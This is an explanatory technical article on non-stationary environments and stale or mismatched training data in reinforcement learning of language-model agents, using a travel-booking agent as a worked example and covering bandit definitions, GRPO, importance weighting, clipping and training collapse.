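# Non-stationary distributions in training and deploying AI agents

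## What does it mean for an agent's surroundings to be non-stationary?

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by acting, observing the result and acting again. Many current agents are language models with access to tools such as a web browser or a payment form. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The standard theory assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same chances of leading to each result. The surroundings are non-stationary when those chances change over time.

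When an agent's surroundings change, behaviour that worked last month may stop working. The people responsible for the agent then find it hard to say why, because the conditions under which the behaviour worked no longer exist.

### A travel-booking agent

An agent that books business trips might be asked for a flight from Lisbon to Oslo and two nights in a hotel, within a budget. In 20 steps, it searches for flights, opens fare pages, compares hotels, fills in passenger details and pays. After step 20, an automatic check looks up the booking and returns 1 if the trip matches the request and 0 if it does not. This score is the agent's only feedback on how well it did.

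The agent chooses its next action using a policy, which here is a neural network that turns everything the agent has observed so far into probabilities over possible actions. A trajectory is one complete attempt, with all its observations and actions in order. The 1 or 0 at the end is the reward, called an outcome reward because it scores only the end result.

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) writes an MDP as $M = \langle S, A, P, R \rangle$. $S$ is the set of possible states and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking $a$ in $s$. If the state is "payment form complete" and the action is "press Pay", $P$ might be 0.95 for a confirmation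 page and 0.05 for an error page. "Markov" means that the current state includes everything from the past that affects what happens next.

According to Padakandla, reinforcement learning algorithms converge on the best achievable values when rewards are bounded and $P$ and $R$ do not vary over time. A reward of 0 or 1 is bounded, but $P$ and $R$ may vary on a live website.

### Probabilities that depend on time

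The non-stationary version of the model adds a time index to the transitions, $P_t(s' \mid s, a)$, and the rewards, $R_t(s, a)$. If pressing Pay succeeds with probability 0.95 in week 1 and 0.60 in week 8, then $P_1 \neq P_8$ and the process is non-stationary, even if every other number stays the same. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) lets the rest of the model vary too, including the available actions and the way the agent observes the state. That wider definition suits software agents. When an airline renames a parameter in its booking tool, the agent can still send the text of its old command, but the command no longer does what it did.

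The change can be abrupt. When the airline replaces its checkout page, the chance that the agent's usual clicks complete a payment drops at once from 0.95 to 0.60. Padakandla represents this with changepoints, random times $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ at which a new pair of $P$ and $R$ replaces the old one. The model is an ordinary MDP if no changepoint ever occurs, but if one occurs at every step, no pair lasts long enough to be sampled twice.

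Surroundings can also change gradually. Suppose that as the summer fills up, the chance of finding a seat within budget falls from 0.80 by less than 0.01 a day. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) expresses such a limit as $|f(i,t) - f(i,t')| < C\,|t - t'|$, where $f$ is any changing part of the model, $i$ is its input, $t$ and $t'$ are two times, and $C$ is a constant, here 0.01 per day. The error from using old data is therefore less than 0.05 after five days, but could be nearly 0.40 after forty.

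When change is periodic, earlier conditions return. If a hotel's reservation system shuts for maintenance between two and four every morning, last night's failures are much more useful for predicting what will happen tonight than at noon. Run and Ding conclude that an agent that keeps only recent evidence can do well under one-way drift but can still fail when an old regime returns, because it has discarded the records it needs. Agents need some regularity of this kind to learn, because, as Khetarpal and colleagues point out, an environment that changes arbitrarily gives no consistent signal.

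### The same change as a hidden variable

The maintenance window complicates the definition because the reservation system's behaviour keeps changing only for an agent that cannot see the clock. If the agent can see the clock, it faces a fixed rule under which requests fail between two and four and otherwise succeed.

Khetarpal and colleagues prove that this technique works for any MDP whose transitions and rewards depend on time. They define a larger state $\hat{s} = [s, t]$ that contains both the old state and the time. The transitions $p(s' \mid s, a, t)$ then become $p(\hat{s}' \mid \hat{s}, a)$, which do not change over time. The agent still observes only $s$, so the non-stationary process has become a stationary one with a hidden part, called a partially observable MDP. The conversion also works in reverse.

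Variables other than time can also be hidden, such as which of two checkout designs the airline is showing or the current policy of another learning system. Khetarpal and colleagues use many agents in one environment as their example. If an airline's pricing algorithm never changes, the booking agent can treat it as a fixed part of the environment, but once that algorithm starts learning, the booking agent's transitions and rewards begin to change. *Forager* (2026), which describes a testbed for agents that learn continually, classes non-stationary rewards as a form of partial observability because the process behind the changes is hidden from the agent.

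Whether a process is non-stationary depends on the observer. The same website can be non-stationary for one agent but not for another if only one of them receives the release notes. Run and Ding's classification has a separate axis for how visible a change is to the agent, ranging from an explicit message that announces the change to observations that fit several different changes equally well.

The redescription does not remove the problem. Khetarpal and colleagues concede that in the general case the agent would need to condition on an unlimited history. Also, once the state includes the date and time, no state ever recurs. "Payment form complete at 14:02 on 3 March" happens only once, and a fixed law that the agent can't sample twice is no easier to estimate than a changing one. The redescription helps when the hidden variable takes a few recurring values, or when someone has recorded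 it. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) studies an unobserved parameter that drifts and may return to earlier values. For the booking agent, logging the version of the checkout page with every attempt would turn part of the apparent drift back into an ordinary variable.

### The dispute over bandits

A bandit is the simplest problem in reinforcement learning. The agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees the reward for that action, with no states to move between. Researchers still disagree about what "non-stationary" means even in this simple setting.

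A bandit is usually called non-stationary when its reward distribution changes over time. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, show that this definition can classify the same bandit as both stationary and non-stationary. Their example has a steady action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and an erratic action whose success probability is set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip before every round. The erratic action can be described in two ways that no agent could tell apart by playing. The bandit is non-stationary if we track the action's success probability, which changes half the time, but stationary if we consider only its rewards, which are 1 with probability 0.5, independently in every round.

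The choice affects how researchers score an agent. One common measure, dynamic regret, compares the agent with an oracle that knows the coin's result in advance. The oracle takes the erratic action when it will yield 1 and the steady one otherwise, so it averages $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$ a round. No real agent can average more than 0.8, so even the best possible agent appears to lose 0.1 in every round. Some algorithms built for changing bandits go wrong in the same way. They keep testing the erratic action at least half the time in case it has become good, which limits their average reward to 0.65 a round.

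Liu and colleagues propose defining stationarity only in terms of what the agent can experience. They would call a bandit stationary if the distribution of a sequence of rewards depends on which actions the agent takes, not on when it takes them. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling (2022)* had used a similar test, exchangeability, which requires that reordering the rounds leaves the joint distribution of all the rewards unchanged. Liu and colleagues object that exchangeability also depends on correlations between the rewards of different actions in the same round, which an agent that sees only one reward per round can never observe.

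Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether an airline's payment page starts out working or broken, and before each of the booking agent's visits there is a probability $q$ that the coin is tossed again. With $q = 1$, every visit is a fresh toss. With $q = 0$, the page never changes. With $q = 0.1$, it switches about once in 20 visits, since half the tosses leave it as it was. In all three cases, the chance that the page works on any given visit is one half before anyone has looked. Under the definition of Liu and colleagues, only the $q = 0.1$ case is non-stationary, because only there is a failure better evidence about the next visit than about a visit next month. If an engineer investigates a failure by asking what changed, the question has an answer when $q = 0.1$ but not when $q = 1$.

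*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) warns that probability theorists and bandit researchers use "stationary" differently. In probability theory, a process is stationary if shifting it in time leaves its distribution the same, so a page that switches at random with $q = 0.1$ is stationary. Bandit researchers call the same page non-stationary because its condition can change from one visit to the next.

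In their simulations, the rewards of two actions shared a large fluctuation, and each reward also had a slower fluctuation of its own. In the sample run they plot, both rewards swung widely, but the better action changed only five times in 1,000 rounds. Across the simulations, the difficulty of the problem depended on the separate fluctuations and hardly at all on the shared one. A holiday rush that makes every airline harder to book is therefore harmless to an agent that only has to choose among airlines, but it matters a great deal to a person trying to explain why bookings fail more often this week.

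### Where the changes come from after deployment

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, name four sources of non-stationarity that affect deployed agents, as part of their argument that such agents should never stop learning. The classification is useful whether or not one accepts that conclusion.

The agent's own actions are one source of non-stationarity. If the booking agent sends thousands of searches to the same hotel site, the site may start requiring visitors to prove they are human, which makes the agent's later attempts harder. Behdin and colleagues give a documented example from the ride-hailing company Lyft, where each match of a driver to a rider moves the driver across the city and so changes which matches are available afterwards.

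An agent's surroundings can change regardless of what the agent does. For example, airlines redesign pages, fares rise before holidays, and a payment provider retires an old interface. Khetarpal and colleagues call this kind of change passive, and change that depends on the agent's actions active. The distinction matters for diagnosis because withdrawing the agent for a week would stop active change but not passive change.

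Goals can also change. Suppose the company that uses the booking agent decides in April to count only refundable fares as successes. A trajectory that booked a non-refundable fare and earned a reward of 1 in March would now earn 0, so $R_t$ has changed. $P_t$ is the same because every page still responds as it did before.

The last source, which Behdin and colleagues call emergent novelty, is situations that the agent never met in training. For example, an airline goes bankrupt between step 12, when the agent picks the fare, and step 19, when it pays. This source fits the formal definition least well, because bankruptcies may have had the same small probability all along. In that case, neither $P_t$ nor $R_t$ has changed, and the agent has reached a part of a fixed process that its training data missed. The effect on the agent is similar, since past experience is no longer a guide, but the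 remedy may differ. More varied training could cover a rare event but not next year's version of a website. Behdin and colleagues support their list with three case studies, in which they judge how prominent each source is. They do not count failures, so the list doesn't show how often each source causes them.

### One score for twenty steps

The booking agent's feedback is sparse: it takes 20 actions and receives one number. Training has to turn that number into changes in the policy, and the basic tool is the policy gradient. Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the neural network, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that it gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $J$ for the average reward. The gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters so as to raise $J$, is

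$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{20}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Each term in the sum is the adjustment that would make one of the agent's actions more probable. The advantage $A(\tau)$ is how much better trajectory $\tau$ went than expected. A positive advantage makes all 20 actions more probable, and a negative one makes them all less probable. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over trajectories that the current policy produces, so data from an earlier version fit the formula less and less well as the policy changes. Practitioners call this lag policy staleness.

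The formula needs some estimate of what to expect. A common method for language-model agents, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), gets one by running the same task several times. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, give the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\operatorname{std}(R) + \varepsilon},$$

where $R_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{R}$ the group's mean, $\operatorname{std}(R)$ its standard deviation and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the agent tries the Lisbon–Oslo trip eight times and succeeds twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about $+1.73$ and each failure about $-0.58$. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and, as Su and colleagues note, the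 group contributes nothing to the gradient. For an agent that succeeds 5 percent of the time this happens in about two groups out of three, since $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$.

Even a mixed group gives a coarse training signal, because every action in an attempt receives the advantage of the whole attempt. *TAPO* (2026), which proposes a finer method, criticises this practice for failing to separate the contributions of individual steps. If an agent finds the right flight and chooses a suitable hotel but then mistypes the passport number, the booking fails and the update discourages all three actions equally. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) gives evidence that such cases are common. It reports that many steps from failed attempts closely resemble steps from successful ones but still receive a negative score.

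### Learning from a failure and explaining it

Credit assignment divides an outcome among the actions that preceded it, producing numbers that the learning system uses to update the policy. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, calls it the shared bottleneck of reinforcement learning for language models. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists multi-step travel planning among the long tasks that suit these agents but are hard to learn from a single final reward. In failure attribution, a person or a model examines a failed task and identifies the step or component that caused the failure, so that someone can repair it.

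Training an agent out of a mistake and identifying the cause of a particular failure can each succeed without the other. Over thousands of groups, GRPO may well stop the agent from mistyping passport numbers, because that action appears more often in failures than in successes and the differences accumulate. The algorithm never identifies the mistyped number as the cause of any particular failure. An engineer can read one log and correctly trace the failure to a wrong digit at step 17, but the policy remains just as likely to repeat the mistake.

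Both still depend on comparing alternatives. Saying that a tight connection chosen at step 7 caused the booking to fail means that a different choice at that step, with everything else the same, would have succeeded, or would have succeeded more often. The policy and the website both behave partly at random, so one run of each alternative proves little, and testing the claim requires comparing success rates over repeated runs. Sparse feedback increases the number of runs needed, because each 20-step run yields a single yes or no.

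Non-stationarity reduces the number of runs available. All the attempts in a GRPO group start from the same state, so differences in reward should reflect differences in action and luck. Suppose the airline changes its checkout page after the fourth of the eight attempts, and the agent doesn't know how to do anything that would get it past the new page. The two successes both fall in the first four attempts. The advantages are still $+1.73$ and $-0.58$, but the update now penalises everything the agent did in the last four attempts, even though the new page made those failures certain.

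An engineer faces the same shortage on a longer timescale. If the agent makes ten comparable bookings a day on a site that changes every two weeks, the engineer gets at most 140 runs on each version of the site and has to split them between the alternatives being compared. If the comparison needs 400 runs, the site will change before they are finished. Behdin and colleagues take the stricter view that an agent in the world can never exactly revisit a situation, since its history has grown in the meantime. The limit is less strict in practice, because engineers can keep a copy of the old site, return it to its state at step 7 and continue with a different choice, or they can wait for a periodic condition to recur. Where they can do neither, a causal claim may require more comparisons than the surroundings allow.

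## Why do an agent's training data shift even when its environment does not?

An agent's training data change even if the airline sites and booking tools it uses stay the same for a whole training run, because the agent produces the data. Each update makes some actions more likely and others less likely, so the next batch of attempts contains different pages and errors. *Continual Learning* (2023) calls this a natural non-stationarity of reinforcement learning, since the agent's observations and rewards depend on its policy. By the field's usual convention, which *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) follows, the environment is stationary because it is fixed, even though the data distribution changes.

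### What one update does to the next batch

The visitation distribution is how often each situation occurs when a given policy acts. It follows from the probability of each complete trajectory $\tau$, which for a 20-step booking is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{20}\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $p(s_1)$ is the probability of the starting situation and $P$ describes how the websites respond. An update changes only $\pi_\theta$, but this factor appears at all 20 steps, so the changes multiply. If the probability of every action in one trajectory rises from 0.90 to 0.95, that trajectory becomes almost three times as common, since $(0.95/0.90)^{20} \approx 2.9$.

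Suppose the agent can search for flights with tool A or tool B. Early in training it picks each with probability 0.5, so 100 attempts give about 50 uses of B. Tool B does badly at first, and after some updates the agent picks it with probability 0.1. The next 100 attempts give only about 10 uses of B. If B's true success rate is near one half, the typical chance error in an estimate of that rate grows from about 7 percentage points to about 16.

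The old evidence about B may also be out of date. Perhaps B failed because the agent kept mistyping passenger details on the forms that B leads to. Once the agent has learned to fill in forms, B might be the better tool, but most of the evidence about B comes from before then. GRPO keeps no table of success rates, so an engineer can't correct the old results, which persist only in the policy's low probability of choosing B. The chance that none of the eight attempts in a group tries B is now $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, compared with 0.004 at the start, so nearly half the groups contain no comparison between the tools.

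Training on a fixed set of recorded bookings would stop the shift. *Continual Learning* points out that imitation learning, in which a system copies recorded behaviour, separates the policy that collects data from the policy that learns. But imitation learning can lead to a worse policy, and it isn't always possible.

Early shifts may also do lasting damage. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested this with image classification, where the experimenters could control the data. They varied the training data for the first 1,000 passes, then trained on the full, correctly labelled set. The effect on accuracy with new images persisted. This is indirect evidence about agents, since an image classifier's outputs don't affect its training data.

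### Value estimates that chase a moving target

Some algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value $V(s)$ of each situation, meaning the average final reward that the current policy earns from there. The final reward comes only after step 20. To learn about earlier steps, the critic uses its own estimate for the next step, a method called temporal-difference learning:

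$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right].$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how far each estimate moves toward the target, $r_t + V(s_{t+1})$. The reward at step $t$, $r_t$, is 0 until the end.

Suppose $V(s_{18}) = 0.40$, $V(s_{19}) = 0.50$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The update moves $V(s_{18})$ toward a target of 0.50, raising it to 0.45. But if the agent has recently learned to use the payment form and now succeeds 80 percent of the time from either step, the correct value is 0.80. The target is still 0.50 because the critic has not yet learned the new value of step 19. Later the target will be 0.60, then 0.70. It changes because the policy has improved and the critic is still learning, even though the website is the same. Any error in the estimate for step 19 also spreads to step 18 and then to step 17.

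GRPO has no critic, but the baseline it uses to judge each attempt also changes as the agent improves. A successful booking has an advantage of $+1.73$ when two of eight attempts succeed, but only $+0.58$ once the agent has improved and six succeed.

### Training on attempts from an older policy

The simplest way to keep training data current is to collect a batch, update the policy, discard the batch and collect another. This method, called synchronous training, is slow because every update waits for the longest attempt. In asynchronous training, some machines generate attempts while others update the policy. The generating machines use a copy of the policy that the trainer replaces only from time to time, so the trainer learns from attempts that an older version of the policy produced.

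*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling et al., 2026) divides this lag into what builds up while the agent is still working and what builds up while the finished attempt waits to be used. Suppose version 100 of the policy writes the first half of an attempt and version 102 writes the second half. The trainer has reached version 103 when the attempt ends and version 108 when it uses the attempt. When the attempt ends, its two halves are 3 and 1 updates behind the trainer, an average of 2. Waiting adds 5 more, bringing the average lag to 7 updates.

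When Li, Ling and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, allowing attempts to lag further behind the current policy slowed early learning, most clearly at a lag of 8 updates. Discarding the oldest attempts can tilt the data towards easy problems, because harder problems tend to need longer attempts, which have more time to age. The researchers' filter therefore gives less weight to lag that builds up while an attempt is being generated if the newer policy still assigns similar probabilities to what the older one wrote. Training with this filter matched the performance of synchronous training and used 47.1 percent less GPU time.

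### Importance ratios

A trainer can also keep old attempts and reweight them. The importance ratio is the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy $\mu$ that generated it:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

In the tool example, the agent used each tool 50 times in the 100 old attempts. The current policy chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, so each use of A gets a weight of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ and each use of B a weight of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. The weighted counts are 90 and 10, which is what the current policy would have produced on average.

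Reweighting a complete trajectory requires multiplying the ratios from every step. The website's probabilities $P$ appear in both numerator and denominator, so they cancel, but only if the website was the same on both occasions. If the airline changed its checkout page after the old attempts, the ratio corrects for the change in the agent but not the change in the website.

The product can also become extreme. A language model writes an action as many tokens, the word fragments that it produces one at a time, and each has its own ratio. If 500 tokens each become 1 percent more probable, the ratio for the sequence is $1.01^{500} \approx 145$. If each becomes 1 percent less probable, it is about 0.007. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure the damage with the effective sample size,

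$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attempt $i$. Eight equal weights give an ESS of 8. One weight of 145 and seven weights of 1 give about 1.1, so the update rests almost entirely on one attempt.

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a lag of 10 updates. Although they capped the importance weights at 8, the effective sample size collapsed, and then reward and accuracy fell abruptly. Training stayed stable at lags of up to 128 updates when they reduced the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size and chose a baseline that reduces the variance of the update. On a mathematics task in which the model used tools over several turns, training with a lag of two updates matched the best synchronous accuracy in about 42 hours instead of 105.

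When training uses a critic, the advantage estimates go out of date as well as the action probabilities. *COPC* (2026) finds that outdated advantage estimates still cause errors after the trainer has corrected the action probabilities, and that the two errors interact, so engineers have to tune the corrections together. With both corrections, training on a search task remained stable throughout, whereas most of the asynchronous methods compared collapsed late in training.

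### Clipping, and a clip that never acted

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from which GRPO takes its update rule, limits how much an algorithm can learn from one piece of data. For each token it maximises

$$\min\left(r_t A,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\right),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. Take a successful attempt with $A = 1.73$. Once the probability of an action has risen by 20 percent, the expression stays at $1.2 \times 1.73 \approx 2.08$ however much further $r_t$ rises, so the action gets no further push. For a failed attempt the push stops once the probability has fallen by 20 percent. The clip limits the use of old data but can't supply attempts that the old policy never made.

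The clip's effect also depends on which policy is used in the denominator of the ratio. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, describes runs in which the generating copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model received new weights only every 96 updates. Accuracy on school mathematics peaked at 73 to 74 percent and then collapsed, finishing at 11, 28 and 10 percent in three runs. The clip had never acted in these runs, so the collapse was not evidence that clipping can't handle stale data. The software had computed the denominator from the trainer's own current weights, which made the ratio exactly 1 for every token when there was one update per batch. The generator was in fact giving its chosen tokens, on a geometric average, more than a thousand times the probability that the trainer gave them. When Pan added a weight based on the generator's recorded probabilities, accuracy finished at 76 to 79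 percent.

Pan also found a fault in a second training program. A queue that should have supplied a new batch at every update supplied the first batch 33 times. The log recorded the intended age of the data at every update, so it did not reveal the fault. The reward of a method that used importance weights fell to zero, but only after update 50, long after the repetition had stopped. An engineer who checked only the updates just before the fall would have missed the cause. With new batches throughout, the method's reward reached 0.70. These are one person's experiments with a small model, but the checks take little effort, and if clipping never occurs when the generator lags behind the trainer, that is reason enough to inspect the code.

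### How lag turns into collapse

Training on data from a stale policy can make a whole run collapse. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics with GRPO and changed only how many updates the generating policy lagged behind the policy being trained. Synchronous training was stable. With a lag of 8, training looked stable until about step 220 and then collapsed. With lags of 16 and 32, it collapsed near steps 150 and 130, and none of the three lagged runs recovered.

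Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to consecutive updates pointing in similar directions. In synchronous training, the directions are nearly unrelated, so errors tend to average out. In lagged training, old data keeps producing much the same update after the trainer has already applied it, so the updates align and the policy overshoots. At a lag of 8, the alignment rose around step 180, some 40 steps before the reward fell.

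Gradient alignment control (GAC) shrinks the part of each update that repeats the previous one, and skips the update if the two are very closely aligned. At a lag of 16, Qwen3-8B trained with GAC reached an average accuracy of 53.7 percent on seven mathematics tests, compared with 48.0 for uncorrected GRPO and 53.8 for synchronous training. This result supports the explanation but doesn't quite prove it, because GAC also makes some updates smaller and skips others, and either change might help by itself.

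### A lower learning rate may only postpone the failure

Engineers often respond to a collapsed run by lowering the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each update. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested when this works. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on competition mathematics, varying $\eta$ and the synchronisation interval $S$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that generates the training data. The table gives the update at which reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

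| Interval $S$ | $\eta = 10^{-6}$ | $\eta = 5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $\eta = 2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $\eta = 10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the product $S\eta$. Every run with $S\eta \le 1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run with $S\eta \ge 3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ collapsed, so the largest stable learning rate falls roughly as $1/S$. This makes sense because the distance between trainer and generator is the sum of all the updates since the last refresh, which grows with both their number and their size.

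The learning rate $\eta$ alone determines when an unstable run collapses. In every run that collapsed, $\eta$ multiplied by the update number at collapse was $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, so the number of updates before collapse is inversely proportional to $\eta$. With $S = 32$, cutting the rate from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-7}$ delays collapse from update 64 to update 320, so the second run would look stable if it were stopped at update 200. A slightly lower rate, $8 \times 10^{-8}$, does seem to prevent collapse, since the 3-billion-parameter model ran at that rate for about 1,400 updates without collapsing.

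Song and colleagues explain the timing of collapse with a model of steady drift. The optimiser rescales updates to a roughly standard size, so once the policy drifts in a constant direction, it moves a distance proportional to $\eta$ at each update. Collapse occurs when the policy has left the region where the old data still give useful guidance. The model fits the results, but the paper lists direct tests of the drift that have not yet been done. The timings are also coarser than they look, because Song and colleagues took measurements only at each refresh. For $S = 32$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, a collapse could not have appeared before update 32.

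In the *GAC* experiment, by contrast, a longer lag brought collapse sooner. The drift model can account for this if the drift had not yet reached full speed, but the difference may also come from the experiments' different models and settings. Nobody has run the comparison that would decide between these explanations. The papers, which share an author, Haofeng Xu, also differ on how much warning to expect. In runs close to the stability boundary, Song and colleagues saw the alignment of updates fall to the level of a healthy run and rise again only near the collapse. They used the same training software as Pan, with one update per batch, so it is worth checking whether their clip was active.

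Song and colleagues repeated the timing test on Qwen3-8B with $S = 16$. Collapse time was again proportional to $1/\eta$, but the product of collapse time and $\eta$ was twice as large, so a value measured on one model can't be used for another.

### Identical weights, different probabilities

Training data can come from a different policy than the one being trained, even when the lag is zero. Generation and training usually run on different software because each benefits from different optimisations. The two programs can compute different probabilities for the next token even with the same weights and text, a difference called the training-inference mismatch.

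The difference comes from rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, $1{,}000 + 4$ rounds to 1,000, and adding the last 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model performs billions of additions, and their order depends on the program and on how many requests the hardware processes together.

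*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the probabilities the generating and training programs assign to the same token differ little on average, but that in extreme cases one was almost 2.7 times the other (a difference of nearly 1 in log probability). In one sentence written by Qwen3-8B, the generating program's most likely next token was "that", while the training program's was a colon.

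Before this study, an engineer could not easily tell whether such differences cause collapse, because lag, poor settings and faulty rewards produce the same falling curve. The researchers therefore built a generating program, VeXact, that matches the training program bit for bit. It uses the same model code and low-level routines, and it fixes the order of additions whatever the batch size. They then compared pairs of training runs, one using VeXact and the other using the popular program vLLM. Both runs used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch and has no clip. This excluded lag and any stabilising mechanism that could disguise the effect.

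The largest model tested was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. With vLLM, its performance improved until about step 280 and then declined. Training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on competition problems from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training reward reached 0.753 and the competition score reached 0.534. A 1.7-billion-parameter model showed the same contrast. Since the runs in each pair differed only in the generating program, the mismatch alone can cause the collapse.

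### Why the usual warning stayed flat

Engineers commonly monitor the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A sharp rise suggests that the policy is changing too fast. But in one GRPO run in the VeXact study, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps while the estimated KL divergence barely changed.

The denominator is again the explanation. In that run, which the study labels "recomputation", the training program recalculated the old policy's probabilities itself, so the measured divergence left out the gap between the trainer and the generator. Suppose the generator gave a token probability 0.20, the trainer gives it 0.10 with the same weights, and an update then raises the trainer's figure to 0.11. The trainer's ratio is $0.11/0.10 = 1.10$, and a common estimate of the divergence, $(r-1) - \log r$, is about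 0.005. Dividing instead by the generator's probability, which actually produced the token, gives a ratio of $0.11/0.20 = 0.55$ and an estimate of about 0.15, some thirty times as much.

The study found the distortion by examining how much each token contributed to the update. With vLLM, the contributions separated by whether the advantage was positive or negative, so the error pushed the policy in a consistent direction and accumulated. This did not happen with VeXact.

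Using the generator's own recorded probabilities ("bypass") made the KL divergence rise visibly, but reward still declined to about 0.4. The researchers' explanation is that the trainer still improves probabilities as the training program computes them, and some of those improvements vanish when the generating program runs the new weights. They tested this on tokens from the first ten updates of a run on school mathematics. For 17.3 percent of the tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction from the one the advantage called for. With VeXact, this happened for none of them. Because the test covered only ten updates, it can't establish how much of the later decline this effect explains.

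Common fixes had made the cause harder to find. Suppose an engineer caps the importance weights at 2 in a collapsing run, and training becomes steady. The engineer may conclude that staleness caused the collapse, but the cap also limits tokens whose weights are extreme because of rounding. The cap may also add bias. When the researchers capped each token's weight and rejected whole attempts with large mismatch, training closely followed the VeXact run. They could judge how well this repair worked only because the VeXact run had no mismatch.

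### Separating lag from rounding

VeXact shows the effect of one cause by removing it. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) measure both causes, rounding and lag, within the same run. For each token, they calculate one extra probability by using the generator's old weights in the training program. In the example above, that probability is 0.10. The generator's 0.20 comes from the same weights, so rounding accounts for $\log(0.10/0.20) \approx -0.69$. The update then changes 0.10 to 0.11, so lag accounts for $\log(0.11/0.10) \approx +0.10$. The sum, about $-0.60$, is the whole gap.

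During training, the rounding part stays about the same size and biases every update by a similar amount. The lag part grows because a biased update enlarges the next lag, which biases the next update further.

A method that corrects for a generator's coarse number format can fail when the generator is out of date. Li, Zhou and Lan trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training without either problem reached an accuracy of 46.5 percent. A method called score centering, which subtracts the average push that the generator's own probabilities would give at each position, also reached 46.5 percent when the generator stored its numbers in a coarse 8-bit format. When the generator was 40 updates out of date by the end of the run, the same method reached only 12.2 percent. Adding importance weights raised that to 32.0 percent. Li,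 Zhou and Lan also propose a correction that treats the two problems separately. Although by their measure it kept the model's probabilities close to those of lag-free training, its accuracy was only 31.7 percent on 64 test puzzles.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Song and colleagues ran most of their settings once, though three runs with different random seeds agreed at $S = 32$. The VeXact researchers repeated their GRPO comparison with other seeds, another dataset and a Llama model. Xu and colleagues leave tool-using agents to future work. A booking agent's attempts would probably be more out of date than mathematics answers by the time they were used for training, because the agent has to wait for websites to load. The VeXact comparison would also be harder to repeat with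 such an agent, because it relied on both runs facing the same problems. On live airline sites, two training runs could differ in how the sites behaved as well as in the generating program.

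## How long does it take to tell a real change from bad luck?

When a deployed agent fails, its surroundings may have changed or it may have been unlucky. An agent that books trips successfully 90 percent of the time fails one task in ten even if nothing changes. Engineers have to establish that performance has declined before they look for the cause, and sometimes that takes more tasks than the agent can complete before its surroundings change again.

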